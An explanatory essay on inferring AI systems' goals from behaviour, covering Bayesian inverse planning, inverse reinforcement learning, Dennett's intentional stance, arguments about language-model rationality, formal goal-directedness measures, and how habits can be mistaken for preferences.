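# Inferring the goals of AI systems that pursue goals only partly coherently

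## How can a goal be inferred from behaviour?

Inverse planning is a method for working out what an agent wants from what it does. An observer lists the goals the agent might have, predicts how an agent with each goal would act, and gives more credence to the goals that make the actual behaviour likely. Cognitive scientists proposed it as a theory of how people infer one another's mental states, in a research programme called Bayesian theory of mind. Machine-learning researchers use nearly the same mathematics to recover an objective from demonstrations, and call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

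Inverse planning has an obvious use on AI systems because developers train modern language models instead of writing goals into them. Anyone who wants to know what a model pursues has to find out at least partly by watching what it does. But inverse planning relies on the agent planning reasonably well towards a fairly stable goal. A language model may act on surface cues, behave differently depending on the role a user gives it, or make different choices from one day to the next.

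### From a goal to an action, and back

*Satisficing Mentalizing* (Pöppel and Kopp, 2019) gives the example of a person walking towards the office kitchen with a mug in her hand. Most onlookers conclude that she wants coffee and believes the kitchen has some, even if they know that the coffee has just run out.

Her *reward function* assigns each outcome or action a number for how much she wants it. Coffee might be worth 10 to her, and each step of the walk might be worth -0.1. Her *planner* is the procedure that turns those numbers into behaviour, including any errors and biases. It might compare two corridors and pick the shorter, or it might pick the corridor she took yesterday. The result is her *policy*, the rule (possibly a random one) that determines what she does in each situation: get up when the mug is empty, go left at the stairs, turn round if the kitchen door is locked. The onlooker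 sees a few of the actions the policy produces, but not the reward function or the planner. Inverse planning infers the reward function by assuming something about the planner.

In the simplest models a goal is a very plain reward function, with one outcome worth reaching and a small cost for every step until the agent gets there. Bayes' rule then turns observations into a judgement about goals:

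P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability of a goal given the actions. The prior, P(goal), is how probable the goal was before the agent moved. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how probable those actions would be for an agent with that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right side for every goal on the list and then scales the results to add up to 1. For brevity, the formula leaves out the agent's environment, such as a floor plan, which the observer can see.

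Most of the work is in estimating the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour given a particular goal. An observer could estimate it by recording how often people who want coffee take the left corridor. Some earlier systems for recognising plans did rely on large records of past behaviour, or on ready-made probabilities, as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). In a building where nobody has been observed before, there are no such records, but an observer with a model of planning can use the floor plan and a candidate goal to compute what a sensible walker would do.

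Nobody is perfectly sensible, so the usual model leaves room for mistakes. It makes the agent *Boltzmann-rational*:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q_g(s, a))

Here s is the situation, a is an action and g is the goal. Q_g(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and then acting well towards g. If each step subtracts one unit of value and nothing else affects it, Q is minus the number of steps. β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random among the available actions, and when β is large it takes the best action almost every time. At values in between, the more value an error loses, the less often the agent makes it.

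Suppose an agent stands at a fork, and the observer thinks goals A and B equally likely. A left turn leaves 3 steps to A or 5 steps to B. A right turn leaves 5 steps to A or 3 to B. Let β be 1. If the agent wants A, turning left has value −3 and turning right has value −5, so the probability that it turns left is

exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.88

If it wants B, the two values swap, and the probability of a left turn is about 0.12. Suppose the agent turns left. Because the priors are equal, the probability that it wants A is now 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. The left turn has multiplied the odds in favour of A by exp(2), or about 7.4. A second, independent choice of the same kind multiplies them by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1, and raises the probability of A to 0.98.

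These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. The first left turn gives A a probability of 0.73 if β is 0.5, and more than 0.99 if β is 3. If the observer had initially thought B nine times as likely as A, the probability of A would be 0.45 after the first turn and 0.86 after the second. A step that is equally good for both goals does not change the probabilities, however many times the agent takes it.

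### Do people infer goals this way?

Baker and colleagues tested the idea on human observers. Participants watched a small circle move through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The grid contained three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that was solid in some versions and had a gap in others. Participants were told that the circle was a member of an intelligent alien species. The animation paused at chosen moments, and they rated how likely each goal was.

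The researchers compared these ratings with the output of four models. M1 gives the agent a single fixed goal. M2 lets the goal change, with a small probability at each step. M3 keeps the final goal fixed but lets the agent visit a subgoal first. The fourth, H, replaces planning over the whole path with a rule of thumb that the goal is probably whatever the last step brought the agent closer to.

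When the circle moved round a wall that had a gap in it, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B to be its goal, even at a point where the latest steps fitted both goals equally well. If the circle had been heading for B, it would have gone through the gap. The three planning models reproduced this pattern because they use the whole path, including the shortcut the circle did not take. The rule of thumb, H, uses only the latest step, so it rated A and B about equally likely.

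Participants did different tasks in two further experiments. In one, they saw the path first and then judged what goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the other, they watched complete journeys and predicted the alien's route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, cross-validated to guard against favouring models just for having more parameters.

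| Model | Assumption about the agent | Goal at the current step | Goal at an earlier step | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2 | A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3 | A fixed goal, perhaps with a subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H | Whatever the last step approached | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best list of goals depends on the task. M2 best matches people's judgments when they infer a goal from a path, and M3 does when they predict a new path. If an alien starts from several places and always passes through the same out-of-the-way square, people expect it to pass through that square next time, as M3 predicts. M1 still predicts the direct route, while M2 treats each detour as a change of mind and so predicts more changes of mind.

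M3's flexibility is also a risk, because with enough subgoals it can explain any path perfectly by counting every wobble as a visit to somewhere. Bayes' rule limits this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so a subgoal is inferred only if it explains large or repeated detours. An observer who considers too few kinds of goal tends to make the opposite mistake and treat purposeful behaviour as noise. In the first experiment, M1 matched people best with β at 0.5, compared with 2.0 for M2 and 2.5 for M3. M1 allows only one kind of goal, so it could account for a winding path only with a lower β, which makes the agent more erratic.

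The high correlations show that the models agree with human onlookers, but not that either was right about a real agent's goal, because the experimenters drew the paths themselves. The participants (16, 16 and 23 people from MIT's subject pool) also knew from the start that they were watching intelligent creatures. Pöppel and Kopp object that studies in this tradition mostly use handmade stimuli and often tune a model's parameters to the very judgements it is meant to match. In the first experiment, the rule of thumb came within 0.01 of the best model, since the last step reveals the goal on most paths. The case for a more complex model rests on the trials with a gap in the wall and on the third experiment, where it is fairly strong.

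### Adding what the agent believes and sees

The 2009 models assume that the agent knows the whole maze, so they exclude the many everyday cases in which we infer the mental states of people acting on false or incomplete beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed this assumption.

In their standard scene, three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, share two parking spaces on a campus, so at most two are there on a given day. A hungry student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the other space, and goes back to the Korean truck. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

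To reproduce this, the model has to infer several hidden things at once. Bayes' rule keeps its form and gains factors:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs | percepts, earlier beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(earlier beliefs, desires, situation)

The first three factors on the right side, read from third to first, follow the order of events. The student's line of sight determines what he perceives, his perceptions change his beliefs, and his beliefs and desires together produce a step by the same Boltzmann rule as before. The last factor is the prior.

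Across 73 scenes, the model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student had true beliefs about everything correlated at 0.72 for desires and not at all for beliefs. A version that assumed walking took him no effort did about as badly (0.75 and 0.10), which suggests that people infer desires partly from how much effort someone makes. A rule that mapped motion cues directly to ratings did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on desires (0.62). In a second experiment, 176 online participants inferred the locations of three food carts by watching someone search for them. The full model's correlation with their judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the motion rule.

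In the first experiment, Baker and colleagues generated 78 scenes and analysed 73. They excluded the other five because the student's path did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. That is reasonable in a study of how people understand sensible behaviour, but it means that the reported fit does not cover agents that pursue their goals only partly coherently.

### The same problem in machine learning

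Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked the inverse question of how to extract the reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. Their aims included teaching machines by example and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that teaching by example can produce a learner that performs nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, without recovering the expert's reward function. Later variants of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are closer to the cognitive models. Bayesian IRL puts a prior on reward functions and computes a posterior, which is the rule for goals given above with a much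 larger set of candidates. Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the most random distribution over paths that still matches the average features of the demonstrations. Where actions have predictable effects, the probability of a path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, which is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths instead of single actions. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, note that IRL and Bayesian theory of mind largely share a formalism, and that work on IRL commonly assumes agents are either optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

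### The assumption that carries the weight

Any action is compatible with any goal if the observer assumes the agent is clumsy enough. The woman with the mug might want to go home but be very bad at finding the exit. The *principle of rationality* rules out this reading. It is the expectation that agents tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs. Baker and colleagues take it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" is the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Infants of six to twelve months apply this expectation even to shapes on a screen, and they can infer any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two.

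The Boltzmann rule relaxes the principle only a little. It adds random slips at the moment of choice, but it uses the values Q of an agent that has already solved its planning problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that planning is itself hard and that much real failure comes from it. The rule also assumes that the slips have no pattern.

The assumption can also fail when somebody acts for an audience. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) used a computer to choose cartoon characters' movements so that an inverse planner, standing in for the viewer, would reach a conclusion fixed in advance. For example, a cartoon baby that wants a cupcake may have to crawl in a slightly inefficient direction to make clear that it is not after the candy. In one study, viewers were nine times more likely to correctly identify the relationship between two characters than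 when the characters simply pursued their goals. The same technique produced a film in which a robot seems helpful for the first half and then turns out to be an obstacle.

The principle is probably close to the truth for people walking to lunch. Baker and colleagues suggest that moving through space towards food is an ancient skill, which humans may both plan well and judge well in others. They also suggest that observers may expect equally good planning in areas where people plan poorly, and so overestimate their rationality. Observers have even less basis for applying this expectation to a language model, because the intuitions behind it come from long experience with animals and people.

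A *partly coherent agent* is a system whose behaviour fits some goal better than chance but departs from it systematically because of habits, context or conflicting preferences. The departures must be systematic because the Boltzmann rule already allows for errors without a pattern.

A habit is a response that a cue triggers whether or not it serves a goal at that moment. A language model might, for example, close every reply with an offer of further help, even after the user has said goodbye and asked for a one-word answer. An inverse planner given fifty such replies would infer with great confidence that the model's goal is to prolong conversations, but the end of a reply may simply trigger the offer. If an agent always turns left at the fork described earlier, ten turns would raise the odds for goal A to nearly 500 million to 1, because the calculation counts each repetition as new evidence.

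A persona is a character, with its own apparent preferences, that a language model enacts in a given context. Suppose one user asks a model to play a thrifty accountant and book a flight, and it picks the cheapest seat. Another user asks it to play the concierge of a luxury hotel, and it picks first class. Each choice fits its persona, but an observer who pools them and looks for one fixed goal will infer that the model is indifferent to price. M2 helps somewhat because it lets the goal change, but it treats changes as random, whereas here the prompt causes them.

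Inconsistent preferences are the hardest of the three to fit into the formula. Suppose a model is offered writing jobs in pairs and chooses the poem over the essay, the essay over the translation, and the translation over the poem. No reward function can rank these jobs that way, since the poem would have to be worth more than itself. Under the Boltzmann rule, the best fit gives all three jobs the same value and treats each choice as a coin toss, even if the model makes the same three choices every time.

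## Does a partly irrational system have goals to be found?

Whether a partly irrational system has goals depends on what a goal is. If a goal must be a reward function, then the language model that chose in a circle between the poem, the essay and the translation has none, though few people would hold a friend to that standard. Philosophers have two main answers. Realists think a goal is a state inside the system that causes its behaviour. Interpretationists think it is a pattern in the behaviour, which an observer picks out by treating the system as rational. Dennett's *True Believers* compares the interpretationist's question to whether a person has style, and the realist's to whether he has a virus, which is an objective matter of what is going on inside him.

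### Predicting a system by assuming it is rational

Dennett's view is a mild realism based on interpretation, and it starts from prediction. Someone who wants to predict a chess computer's next move could take the *physical stance* and use the laws of physics to calculate what its circuits will do. She could take the *design stance*, assume that the machine works as its designers intended, and consult the program. Or she could take the *intentional stance*, assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and look for a good move. Only the intentional stance is fast enough to use during a game.

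*True Believers* describes intentional prediction in four steps. First, the observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent. Second, she works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. These beliefs are usually the relevant truths its experience has made available. Third, she works out what it ought to want, which for people and animals starts with things like survival, food and comfort. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further those desires based on those beliefs.

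Inverse planning reverses the last step, inferring the desire from the action. Dennett's observer can attribute many desires to a system before seeing it act, because she knows what creatures of that kind need. A language model has no needs like hunger, and its developers' purposes and its user's instructions only partly determine what it does. The observer therefore learns little from the third step and has to infer the model's desires from its behaviour.

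Predictions from the intentional stance can be quite loose. Dennett (1991) remarks in *Real Patterns* that in chess the stance can usually eliminate only ninety per cent of the legal moves. He still holds that a system has beliefs and desires in the full sense if the stance reliably predicts its behaviour. This condition excludes a lectern, even though it behaves exactly as if it believed it stood in the best spot in the world and wanted to stay there. Everyone could already predict that the lectern would stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds nothing.

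### What happens when the system makes mistakes

*True Believers* tells the observer to start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require. It gives no method for revising and leaves the hard cases to another paper, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), in which Dennett answers an objection from the philosopher Stephen Stich.

Stich pointed out that people easily describe one another's false and irrational mental states. When a neighbourhood boy gives him the wrong change at a lemonade stand, Stich assumes that the boy is bad at mental arithmetic, not that he has strange beliefs about the value of coins or wants to cheat. People should find such errors hard to describe if attributing beliefs meant treating the believer as rational. Stich proposes instead that people understand others by comparing them with themselves, including their own weaknesses.

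Dennett replies by filling in the story. The lemonade costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a 25-cent coin, and the boy hands back 11 cents instead of 13. When the customer points this out, we expect the boy to look surprised, blush and hand over two more cents. We expect surprise because we think he believed the change was right, and a blush because we think he does not want to cheat. We also assume that he can see the right answer once he looks again. So we make sense of nearly everything in the episode, except the slip itself, by treating him as rational. Dennett thinks there may be no right answer as to whether the boy believed that 25 minus 12 is 11 or that the coins in his hand came to 13. Either belief would clash with other things he evidently believes. To explain the slip, the observer has to move to the design stance and ask how children do subtraction.

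This works well for a single slip, where there is nothing more to predict. It works less well if the boy short-changes every customer by two cents. The error is then a regularity, and calling it a lapse from rationality leaves out one of the most useful facts about him. Dennett's framework can handle this case only with a mixed description, in which goals explain part of the behaviour and a mechanism explains the rest. A partly coherent agent needs such a description most of the time.

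### Charity and humanity

Interpreters of speech have the same difficulty, because they must work out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time. Under Donald Davidson's *principle of charity*, they should choose the interpretation that makes the speaker mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's standards. Richard Grandy instead proposed a *principle of humanity*, under which they should choose the interpretation on which the speaker's beliefs, desires and surroundings are related to one another as they would be for an ordinary person.

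Grandy's example shows how the two differ. Paul arrives at a party and announces that the man with the martini is a philosopher. He can see a man drinking water from a martini glass, who is not a philosopher. The only man drinking a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. An interpreter who aims to make Paul right as often as possible should take his remark to be about the man in the garden. The principle of humanity gives the sensible reading, that Paul has made a natural mistake about the man he can see.

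A language model might call a plan safe in one conversation and dangerous in another, where the question is worded differently. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter should look for a reading that makes the two statements consistent. Perhaps the new wording changed which risks were in question. She should accept a contradiction only if she finds no such reading and the model is otherwise generally sensible. Under the principle of humanity, she should ask whether a person in the same position would contradict herself in the same way. People's answers do shift with wording, so she may attribute both inconsistent beliefs to the model.

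An interpreter who follows the principle of charity can thus explain away an inconsistency that somebody assessing the model needs to know about. The principle of humanity lets her acknowledge the inconsistency, but it depends on her resembling the system. A language model resembles people in some ways because it learns from human writing, but it can also fail in ways that no person would. Dennett doubts that the two principles differ as much as Stich supposes, because when we ask what we would think in someone's place, we rely heavily on our sense of what one ought to think there. That seems right about people, but it helps little with a system whose characteristic errors we do not share.

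### Two patterns in one record

*Real Patterns* offers a test for whether a pattern exists. Dennett prints six frames of black and white dots. A program made each frame from ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white, and then added random noise, more in some frames than in others. Listing every dot in a frame takes 900 bits. If the noise changed only a few dots, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. By this test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

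Describing the image as stripes plus exceptions saves fewer bits as the noise grows. By the standard formula from information theory, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred has the wrong colour, and about 730 if a quarter do. If half do, it takes 900 bits, as many as listing every dot, so no striped pattern remains even though the same program printed the image. By analogy, if attributing a goal to an AI system does not help compress a record of its behaviour, then on Dennett's account the pattern is not there, even if a developer trained the system to pursue that goal.

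Dennett also argues that two observers can find different patterns in the same noisy data, each treating as noise part of what the other treats as pattern. Both can predict what comes next better than chance, but they will make different errors. Two accounts of one person's beliefs and desires could differ in the same way, and Dennett thinks there need not be a deeper fact that determines which is right.

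Suppose a model books 100 flights, choosing each time between two offers. It takes the cheaper offer all 60 times that offer is listed first. In the other 40 cases, it takes the cheaper offer 20 times and the first-listed offer 20 times. Anna concludes that the model wants to save money and makes occasional mistakes. Ben concludes that it has a habit of taking the first offer and occasionally departs from it. Each conclusion fits 80 bookings and needs about 72 bits to list the exceptions, compared with 100 bits for the full record. The 20 bookings Anna counts as mistakes are the ones that best support Ben's conclusion. More lists with the cheaper offer second would not help decide between the two conclusions if the model kept dividing its choices equally.

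A better description than either is that the model takes an offer that is both cheaper and first, and otherwise chooses as if at random. Only the 40 divided cases then have to be listed, at one bit each, so the description needs about 40 bits plus a few to state the rule. Anna and Ben were stuck because each of them allowed only one kind of explanation. Some disputes won't end this way, because one observer may prefer a simple pattern with a lot of noise and another a detailed pattern with little, and Dennett leaves that choice to their purposes. But when a goal and a habit explain a system's choices equally well, that may be a sign that the system has both.

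### Goals as causes

A realist would look at the system's internal states instead of counting bits. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended representationalism, the view that a system wants something only if it has an internal state that represents that thing and plays the right part in causing its actions. Anna and Ben could look inside the booking model for a signal that tracks price, change it, and see whether the bookings change. They could do the same for position on the list. If both signals affect the choice, the model has something like a goal and a habit in competition.

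Realism therefore easily explains how a partly irrational system can have goals. A goal can be present even if a stronger habit overrides it nearly every time and it hardly shows in behaviour. Conversely, a system that looked up every answer in an enormous table could behave as if it had a goal without representing one. But it is hard to say which internal states count as goals. A model can represent prices without having low prices as a goal, and the states that influence its choices may not divide neatly into goals and habits.

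### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply both views to language models. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world. In one experiment they discuss, researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it a board or the rules. A separate classifier, given only the model's internal activations, predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

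They are much less sure that AI systems have dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires also require. As evidence for such dispositions, they cite coding agents that break a task into parts, write and test software across several files, and try again when a plan fails. An interpretationist would naturally describe this behaviour in terms of goals. However, the goals come from the user's prompt, each session usually starts without memory of earlier ones, and several layers of training and instruction pull the behaviour in different directions.

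The most serious threat, in their view, is instability. A small change in a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the outputs as many means to one end. They suggest two replies:

- Each session might produce a separate agent. The one that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another session was writing.
- One stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the variety, with the model sometimes saying things that it does not believe.

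The idea of separate agents is easier to test, because it predicts that behaviour within a session will be consistent. "Pleasing the user" could fit almost any output, so it adds little until someone specifies in advance what would and would not please a given user. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question of goals open. They think representationalists will find it easier to answer, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals, although an internal state that guides behaviour only under some prompts may not qualify as a belief either.

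Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, goes further and argues that the way language models produce text guarantees preferences that someone could exploit. His argument has four premises:

1. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. It then outputs the likeliest word or draws one at random according to the probabilities.
2. In an ideally rational model these probabilities would depend on what sentences mean. Its answers to "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?" would therefore all reflect one set of probabilities over complete rankings of A, B and C.
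3. The model spreads its probability over several rankings, because training rewards accurate prediction of varied human text and penalises extreme confidence.
4. With enough rankings in play, there will be some options on which the likeliest answers form a cycle.

He illustrates the last step with a model that gives the ranking A > B > C a probability of 0.4, and gives B > C > A, C > A > B and C > B > A 0.2 each. A beats B in the first and third of these rankings, so the model answers "A" with probability 0.6 when the choice is between A and B. Likewise, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. A model that always outputs the most likely answer therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Somebody could repeatedly trade it A for B, C for A and B for C, charging a small fee for each swap (a *money pump*). The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's voting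 paradox, with rankings in place of voters.

Goldstein accepts that people sometimes have intransitive preferences too. But he thinks a person's choices are best explained as an attempt to get what she wants, disturbed by noise or particular biases, while a language model's choices are better explained by its word probabilities than by desires. He concludes that interpretationists should doubt whether such systems could have beliefs and desires.

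The word "guaranteed" is too strong for a model that always gives its most likely answer. Suppose it gives A > B > C a probability of 0.4, and B > A > C and B > C > A 0.3 each. It is as uncertain as before, but it consistently chooses B over both others and A over C. When the rankings line up along a single scale, as preferences about room temperature might, such a model produces no cycles, however many rankings there are. Random drawing occasionally produces cycles from any two different rankings. But a Boltzmann-rational agent also produces occasional cycles because it sometimes errs, even though it has a well-defined reward function. Goldstein mentions that possibility in a footnote and leaves it for further research.

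The most damaging objection is to the third premise. Goldstein considers a model that is certain about its own preferences, and answers that training on text penalises certainty. But developers then train chatbots with reinforcement learning, which he mentions but treats as irrelevant. Reinforcement learning rewards good outputs instead of accurate predictions, so if one choice reliably gets more reward than another, training tends to push the probability of that choice towards 1. That leaves little uncertainty to produce a cycle of preferences. How far this has happened is an empirical question, and experimenters have measured how often models' choices are transitive.

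Explaining a model's output by its word probabilities does not rule out explaining it by goals as well. Neurons explain a person's movements in more detail than her desires do, but her desires are still a real pattern in what she does. The same could be true of a model if its word probabilities followed a pattern of wants.

Goldstein concedes that his argument applies only when someone asks the questions in separate conversations. Within a single conversation, the model can see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them, so there may be an "agent of the context" even if there is no agent of the model. Anyone who infers goals from a model's behaviour therefore has to decide first whether to pool conversations or treat each one as a different subject.

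### Three formal versions of the stance

The booking model is half planner and half habit, which makes it a useful test for attempts to turn the intentional stance into mathematics.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use Bayes' rule to choose between two kinds of description. A *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, as in "take the first offer". An *agent* is a description in terms of something that the system optimises, as in "minimise the price". The observer lists descriptions of both kinds, gives them prior probabilities and calculates

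P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) / P(behaviour)

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) describe the method as a variant of Bayesian IRL and note that its inventors tested it only in small grid worlds.

If the calculation includes only Anna's goal and Ben's habit, with equal priors and an error rate of one in five for each, it gives the booking model a 0.5 probability of being an agent. This does not mean that half of the model's behaviour is goal-directed, since a model that tossed a coin for every booking would also get 0.5 if its tosses came out even. The figure is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the 40 divided cases had split 22 to 18 in favour of the cheaper offer, the odds for "agent" would have been 256 to 1. When the truth is a mixture, comparing only two pure hypotheses tends to produce near-certainty about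 whichever is slightly less wrong. Adding the mixed rule to the hypotheses would help, but someone would have to decide whether it counts as an agent or a device.

Xu and Rivera propose a related ratio that compares how likely a policy is to come from nearly optimal pursuit of a randomly chosen reward function with how likely it is to come from choosing a policy at random. They trained classifiers to estimate this ratio in artificial environments with ten states and four actions. The most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state instead of moving to another. A system that merely had a habit of moving might therefore be classified as pursuing a goal.

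McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, raise a deeper problem for any test of this kind. They suppose that an observer already knows a system's whole policy, so lack of data is not an issue. The observer may attribute to the system any combination of a goal and an imagined environment for which the policy is optimal. The system only has to behave like an ideal agent that believed it was in that environment and wanted to maximise its chance of succeeding at least once, even if the system's real environment is different.

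Every system provably has at least one reading on which its policy is optimal, though that reading may be trivial. If the policy is deterministic, an observer can even make it the only optimal policy by attributing to the system the belief that any other action would make success impossible. A booking model that took the cheaper offer on weekdays and the first offer at weekends would then count as perfectly rational. If it tossed a coin between the two offers, no environment would make its policy the only optimum, because each deterministic policy in the mixture would do equally well. It would still be optimal in an environment where its actions made no difference. With limited memory, however, a random policy can be the only optimum. For example, a driver who cannot remember which exits she has passed may do best by choosing at random at each one.

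The formalism therefore gives a reading for a half-habitual system as well as for a perfect planner, and does not rank one reading above another. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this is a crucial gap and suspect that the solution lies in bounded rationality. Dennett's remark about the lectern suggests that another part of the solution is to prefer readings that predict something the observer did not already know. The result also means that the agents-and-devices test has to rely on which goals the observer lists and how much prior probability she gives them, since it cannot work by finding behaviour that only an agent could produce. A related proof shows that an observer cannot separate a system's reward function from its planner using behaviour alone.

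Even a legitimate reading of an agent's behavior can mislead about its beliefs. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that needs to succeed only once and cannot see whether it already has. Nine times in ten it succeeds at the first step and enters situation X, where action A would bring a second, useless success. Otherwise it fails and enters situation Y, where only action B would succeed. The best policy is always to take B, because the agent's choice matters only in Y. Someone who assumed the agent was simply acting on its best guess about where it was would conclude that it thought it was in Y, which is probably false.

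*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a non-agent. The score is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The observer picks a reward function as a candidate goal and, for each level of reward that a policy could achieve, finds the most random policy that achieves it. In a simple choice between options, this gives the Boltzmann rule, with a different β for each level. She then finds which of these policies best predicts the system's real choices, and scores the goal by how much better that policy predicts them than uniform guessing does. If she does not know the goal, she takes the highest score among all the candidates.

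For a choice between two offers, the score ranges from 0 to 1 bit per choice. The table gives this score for the booking model and four other systems facing the same 100 lists, alongside the results of the simplified agents-and-devices test. The table assumes that the cheaper offer always saves the same amount and that random choices occur at their expected frequencies.

| System | Probability of "agent" | Score if it can care only about price | Score if it can care about price and list position |
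|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheaper offer | about 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always takes the first offer | about 0 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Half planner, half habit | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.6 |
| Takes the cheaper offer, with random slips one time in five | about 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Tosses a coin every time | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the probability of "agent", the score separates the half-habitual system from the coin-tosser. But if price is the only candidate goal, it does not distinguish a habit from random slips, since both systems take the cheaper offer 80 times in 100. If list position is also a candidate goal, the score does distinguish them, but the habit then counts as a desire to take whatever comes first. A system that always takes the first offer, regardless of price, is then as goal-directed as one that always takes the cheapest.

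## What goes wrong when the observer assumes a near-rational planner?

Random mistakes, which the Boltzmann rule allows for, do little harm because they cancel out over many choices, but errors caused by a habit do not.

### A habit that looks like a preference

Suppose a language model chooses between a coding task and a writing task 20 times and picks coding 16 times. The observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses, "prefers coding" and "prefers writing". Under either one, she expects the model to pick its favourite with probability 0.88, so each choice multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen task by about exp(2). The four writing choices cancel four of the coding choices, and the remaining 12 bring the odds for "prefers coding" to about exp(24) to 1, or 26 billion to 1.

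If the model really does prefer coding and picks it 80% of the time, the observer infers the right goal but is overconfident because she overestimates the model's reliability. With the correct figure of 0.8, she would have ended at odds of about 17 million to 1.

Now suppose the model has no preference between tasks but picks the first one listed 80% of the time, and coding is always listed first. It will typically produce the same 16-to-4 split, and the observer will reach the same odds of 26 billion to 1 in favor of a preference the model doesn't have.

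She could add a third hypothesis, "picks the first-listed task 80% of the time", but this barely helps. On these 20 choices it beats "prefers coding" by only about 1.7 to 1, and only because she guessed a reliability of 0.88 for the preference. With a reliability of 0.8, a preference for coding would predict the data exactly as well as the habit does. As long as coding stays at the top of the list, even a thousand more choices could not distinguish the two.

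Reversing the list does help. Suppose the model makes 20 more choices with writing listed first, and again picks the first-listed task 16 times. The table gives the natural logarithm of the probability of the data under each hypothesis, so numbers closer to zero mean a better fit. A difference of one unit, called a *nat*, changes the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of about 2.7.

| Hypothesis | First 20 choices | All 40 choices |
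|---|---|---|
| Prefers coding (0.88) | −10.5 | −45.1 |
| Prefers writing (0.88) | −34.5 | −45.1 |
| Picks the first-listed task (0.8) | −10.0 | −20.0 |
| Tosses a coin | −13.9 | −27.7 |

After 40 choices, the evidence favors the habit over either preference by about 25 nats, or more than 70 billion to 1. An observer who never considered the habit is back at even odds between the two preferences. If she also lets the model's reliability vary, she will conclude that it chooses at random. She is right about its preferences but misses a pattern that predicts the data better than random choice does, by 7.7 nats, or about 2,200 to 1.

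She could have noticed the problem by checking how well her best hypothesis fit the choices. Either preference predicts about 5 mistakes in 40 choices, and the model made 20. But if she had run the same check on the first 20 choices, she would have found nothing wrong, since 4 mistakes are close to the 2 or 3 that "prefers coding" predicts.

### Why the observer's confidence is no guide

Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the observer's list. If none of them describes how the behaviour really arises, her model is misspecified, and her belief usually piles up on whichever hypothesis is least bad. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how bad each one is:

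D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the real probability of action a, and q(a) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it. D is the average number of nats per choice by which the truth predicts better than the hypothesis. After n choices, the odds between two hypotheses that started level are roughly

exp(n × (D₂ − D₁)) to 1

in favour of the one with the smaller divergence, D₁. When coding always comes first, "prefers coding" has a divergence of 0.03 nats per choice from the model's real behaviour, and "prefers writing" has one of 1.23. The gap is 1.20, and 20 choices turn it into the 24 nats of the example.

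The odds depend only on the gap between the two hypotheses' log-likelihoods. If both hypotheses fit each choice five nats worse, the observer would be just as confident. Her odds of 26 billion to 1 therefore show that one explanation fits better than the other, but not whether either is true.

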